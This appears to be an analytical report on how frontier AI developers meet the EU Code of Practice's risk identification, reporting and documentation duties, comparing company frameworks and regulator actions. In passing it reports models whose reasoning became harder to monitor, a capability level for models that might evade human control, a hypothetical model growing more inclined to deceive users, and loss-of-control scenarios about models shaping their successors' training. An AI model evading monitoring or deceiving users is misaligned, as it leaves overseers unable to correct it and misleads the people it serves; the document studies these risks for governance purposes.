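A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the parts on identification and modelling must include:

- a description of how the signatory searched for risks beyond the four specified ones;
- its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems;
- the results of its risk modelling;
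- each systemic risk it found, with reasons and an estimate of probability and severity.

The list does not mention scenarios or model-independent information. The argument that a company may therefore send its modelling results without the scenarios behind them is weak, because the Measure's opening words require a description of the results of identification and analysis, and Commitment 2 treats writing scenarios as one of the two elements of identification. Samwald and colleagues also introduce the list with "including", so it is not complete. The AI Office could therefore expect to see the scenarios, though it would struggle to object to a report that gave each one a single line.

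Other parts of the report can show that a scenario is missing. Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 also requires a high-level account of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. If an official reads that copies of a model select the training data for its successor, they could ask why the signatory has no loss-of-control scenario about retraining.

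The full report may arrive up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report with its justification for release and any material changes in the risk landscape. The interim report need not describe how the signatory identified risks or modelled pathways. Officials could therefore read that a risk is acceptable up to three weeks before they can check the reasoning, while people are already using the model. The signatory must still finish the assessment before release.

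### Files and public summaries

Measure 10.1 covers information that is not in the Model Report. A signatory must keep track of its processes, its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a particular method, so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. It need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks.

Suppose a team chooses an event tree over a Bayesian network in a meeting, and the only record is an email. If the Office asks for the reasons two years later, the company may write its explanation only then, and that explanation will probably be tidier than the original discussion. The Measure's ten-year retention rule doesn't clearly cover the email, because the rule comes after a separate list of documents on architecture, evaluations and safeguards.

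Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| Part of the work | In the Model Report | In the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Search for further risks | Yes | Not required |
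| Scenarios | Not named, but probably covered | Not required |
| Model-independent information | Not named | Not required |
| Results of risk modelling | Yes | At most a high-level description |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Yes | At most a high-level description |
| Reasons for choosing a method | No, but available on request | Not required |

There is a good case for keeping some scenarios secret. For example, a detailed route to a biological weapon, with its bottlenecks marked, would help an attacker. The case is weaker for the retraining scenario, which contains no instructions a criminal could use.

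### Separate frameworks for compliance

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's new law on frontier AI and "other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice. OpenAI likewise keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under the Californian law and the public summary of the Framework the Code requires. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

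Google kept a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, uses much of the Code's vocabulary, such as "high-impact capabilities" and "model-independent information".

A staff member at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, tentatively welcomed Google's choice in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and argued that the other two companies had not needed to separate their documents. One advantage of separation is that a company can promise more in a voluntary policy if its lawyers know that regulators will judge the company on another document. A disadvantage is that the company works with two sets of definitions. For example, harmful manipulation appears in OpenAI's compliance document but is no longer a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework.

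The published documents show little sign of the open track. OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chatbot that slowly made thousands of users seriously ill would not fit that example, because no single incident would cause the harm. The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of harm, but OpenAI's list contains only the four specified risks.

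Google describes a wider search that draws on internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research. It also settles on four domains: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. The last includes models that speed up AI development so much that society becomes less able to manage AI risks. The Code's first draft listed a similar risk, automated AI research, separately.

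Neither company has publicly named a candidate risk that it considered and rejected. They may have done so in their Model Reports, where Measure 7.3 requires them to describe how they identified risks. But the public record is consistent with the concern that companies would treat the four specified risks as a complete list.

OpenAI's wording also departs from the Code on updates. One of the Code's exceptions to the six-monthly Model Report update applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update, and considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not *materially* changed. If further training made a model more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable, OpenAI's exception would apply even though the Code's would not. However, OpenAI also promises an update whenever the basis for calling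 a risk acceptable has been materially undermined, which might require an update in this case.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, lists testing before release, system cards (public reports on individual models), outside testers and the two frameworks. It does not discuss scenarios or pathways to harm. Its most detailed example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its most advanced cyber models.

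### Harmful manipulation in the published documents

Harmful manipulation is a useful risk for comparing the three companies, because two of them left it out of their policies before the Code and the third, OpenAI, dropped it in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Not among the risks named when it announced its compliance framework | A listed systemic risk | A listed misuse domain |
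| Scenarios | Threat scenarios in voluntary Risk Reports on catastrophic risks | General commitment to develop them; influence operations and election interference given as examples | States that it has developed specific scenarios for the domain |
| Pathways | None in the announcement | Handled mainly through monitoring after release | General method: find the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities they need |
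| Risk tier | None in the announcement | None yet; approach "exploratory" | A critical capability level |

Anthropic's announcement lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The full framework held by the AI Office may also cover manipulation. When it signed the Code, Anthropic singled out catastrophic risks, particularly CBRN weapons. According to AiNews, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which describe threat scenarios as well as capabilities and safeguards. Of the three companies, Anthropic has made the clearest public commitment to describing scenarios, but that commitment is part of its voluntary policy.

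OpenAI states that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four specified risks, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to the fourth, manipulation. This appears to fall short of Measure 3.4, which requires an estimate for every identified risk, and Measure 4.1, which requires measurable tiers for every specified risk.

OpenAI argues that many of these risks are better addressed by monitoring after release than by testing before it. That is plausible for influence operations, because monitoring might reveal that 200 accounts belong to one customer, which a test cannot do. But a team needs a pathway to decide what to monitor, and without one it could easily miss a customer like the consultancy in the referendum scenario. Developers also couldn't monitor private use of a model that anyone can download.

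The Code has no exemption for risks that are hard to measure, but OpenAI could still meet Measure 3.4 with a qualitative estimate. A company that openly calls its approach exploratory gives the AI Office more to question than one whose public documents do not mention the subject.

Google is the only one of the three with a published threshold. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, version 3.0 of its framework set it at powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts. The definition leaves out the actor and the steps that lead to harm. It may also fit the referendum scenario badly. Unless Google counts scale as "systematic" change, the consultancy's model could change the result while staying below the threshold.

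Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of its capability levels, reasoning that such a model lacks the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios. If a level is set wrongly, no later step in the framework is certain to correct the error.

### Choices that look like measurements

System cards contain more detail than frameworks, but readers can easily miss the judgements in them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

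Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if evaluators leave them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and Martino Lena considers it defensible. But if a risk model used scores from two companies with different rules, it would show a difference that might not exist.

Her other example from the card concerns loss of control. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In an event tree, this weakens monitoring as a safeguard and puts more weight on an assumption about the model's propensities, which are what the analyst is worried about. Measure 7.5 of the Code partly covers this problem, giving reasoning that humans find less legible as an example of information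 the Model Report should contain.

Martino Lena argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the provider decides which choices are worth explaining. She proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the steps that require value judgements. Providers would state what they chose at each step and why, but the Code would not prescribe the choice.

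Measure 10.1 already requires signatories to record "key decisions", but lets each signatory choose which ones are key. For identification and modelling, a list of decisions to record could include how the company interprets "specific to high-impact capabilities", which candidate risks it rejected, what it compares its model with, and which scenarios it merged. Officials could then compare answers across companies, though companies might still copy one another's explanations.

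The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 includes a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Measures 2.2 and 3.3 would give signatories a clearer idea of what to write down.

### Comparisons by outsiders

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares Measure 2.1 of the Code with the published frameworks of leading developers. Its companion, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), does the same for the developers' criteria for accepting risk. The comparison covers eight companies and lists frameworks for five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

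The method is better suited to comparing published policies than to assessing compliance. The institute used Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025, both older than the final Code, so the comparison cannot show what signing changed. Both companies have since published the documents they wrote for regulators. The institute also paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for each identified risk. The actual text allows other criteria for risks outside the four specified risks, so a company could fall short of the paraphrase and still adhere to the Code.

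METR (2025) wrote an example Safety and Security Framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. It contains placeholders for a company to fill in, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

The GovAI staff member's review of Google's framework is qualitative and gives no score. The reviewer praises the new "tracked" capability levels, which trigger an assessment before a risk becomes severe, but finds that the framework does not explain when outside experts take part, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also calls one of the new levels, for models that might evade human control, "notably vague", and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. The same objection would apply to any pathway that used this level as a step.

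### Why biological assessments are hard to compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the Code leaves providers so much discretion that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and officials struggle to compare their assessments of biological risk. Most evaluations have focused on ordinary public releases, and outsiders know little about how companies respond to worrying findings.

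OpenAI's and Google's frameworks define threat actors differently. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers "novice actors", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help they get against the tools available in 2021. Google's levels, as the GovAI staff member summarises them, cover actors with low to medium resources. A skilled biologist with little money would belong to Google's group but not to OpenAI's. Google's two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the reviewer notes that the framework does not explain the difference.

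The choice of baseline can change the result even when the evidence is the same. Suppose 6% of novices complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 9% with AI models already on the market and 12% with a new model. The new model doubles the success rate compared with 2021 and raises it by a third compared with existing models. Two companies could each report one of these figures accurately, and an official would have no way to tell that their models were equally dangerous.

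GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release;
- report how well safeguards withstand attempts at misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The standard format would help most with risk modelling. It would need to include at least the baseline, the participants' skills and whether the safeguards were switched off, because a modeller needs all three to use a result in a pathway.

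Trusted access programmes, which give vetted users models with fewer restrictions, require new scenarios. The actor might be an employee of an approved laboratory or someone using stolen login details, and the model's refusals may no longer be a defence. The Model Report must already describe differences in safeguards and risks between versions of a model (Measure 7.1), so the recommendation to add these scenarios makes an existing duty more specific.

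Linking thresholds to specific responses would go further than current practice. Under the Code, signatories need only describe the safeguards for each tier at a high level, and Google reserves the right to choose specific ones when a model reaches a level. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need. That is reasonable for a level several years away, but less so for one a model may reach within months.

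Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, find no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Any estimate that assumes safeguards stop half of all attackers therefore depends on a figure that each company measures differently.

GovAI belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the AI Office chose to monitor CBRN risks from AI, according to SecureBio (2026), another member. Membership gives GovAI's proposals a better chance of reaching officials. Some of these proposals would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

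### Marginal risk in the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office and the signatories use the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed "marginal-risk clauses", according to Digital Magazin's account of the report the Office published on 3 August. Such a clause lets a company release a riskier model than it otherwise would if competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones.

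The AI Office says companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure. Digital Magazin infers that a company would have to document which competitor's model it used for comparison and which of its own checks it still carried out. Evidence about competitors' models therefore becomes more important, since a company that relied on a careless comparison could lose the exception. The Office has not yet decided how to establish that a rival model is less safe.

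The position could affect Google, whose framework treats the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as one factor in judging whether a risk is acceptable. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of its own release "likely low". Google applies this reasoning routinely, not just in exceptional cases, and may have to restrict its use if the AI Office regards it as a marginal-risk clause.

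The legal weight of a meeting report is uncertain because a summary of a discussion may not count as AI Office guidance that signatories must follow when interpreting the Chapter.

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its power to demand information from providers in August 2026, but sources disagree on the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and an article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is very probably right. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models and dealt with the Office directly. He also places the requests three weeks after enforcement began on 2 August, which is consistent with 24 August. That day was a Monday, whereas 29 August was a Saturday.

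According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

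Neither account mentions questions about risk identification, scenarios or modelling. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks, so the Office may have asked about these topics in general terms.

The questions on external evaluations could indirectly cover scenarios. A company that skipped these evaluations because its model was "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one would have to tell the Office which scenarios it had compared.
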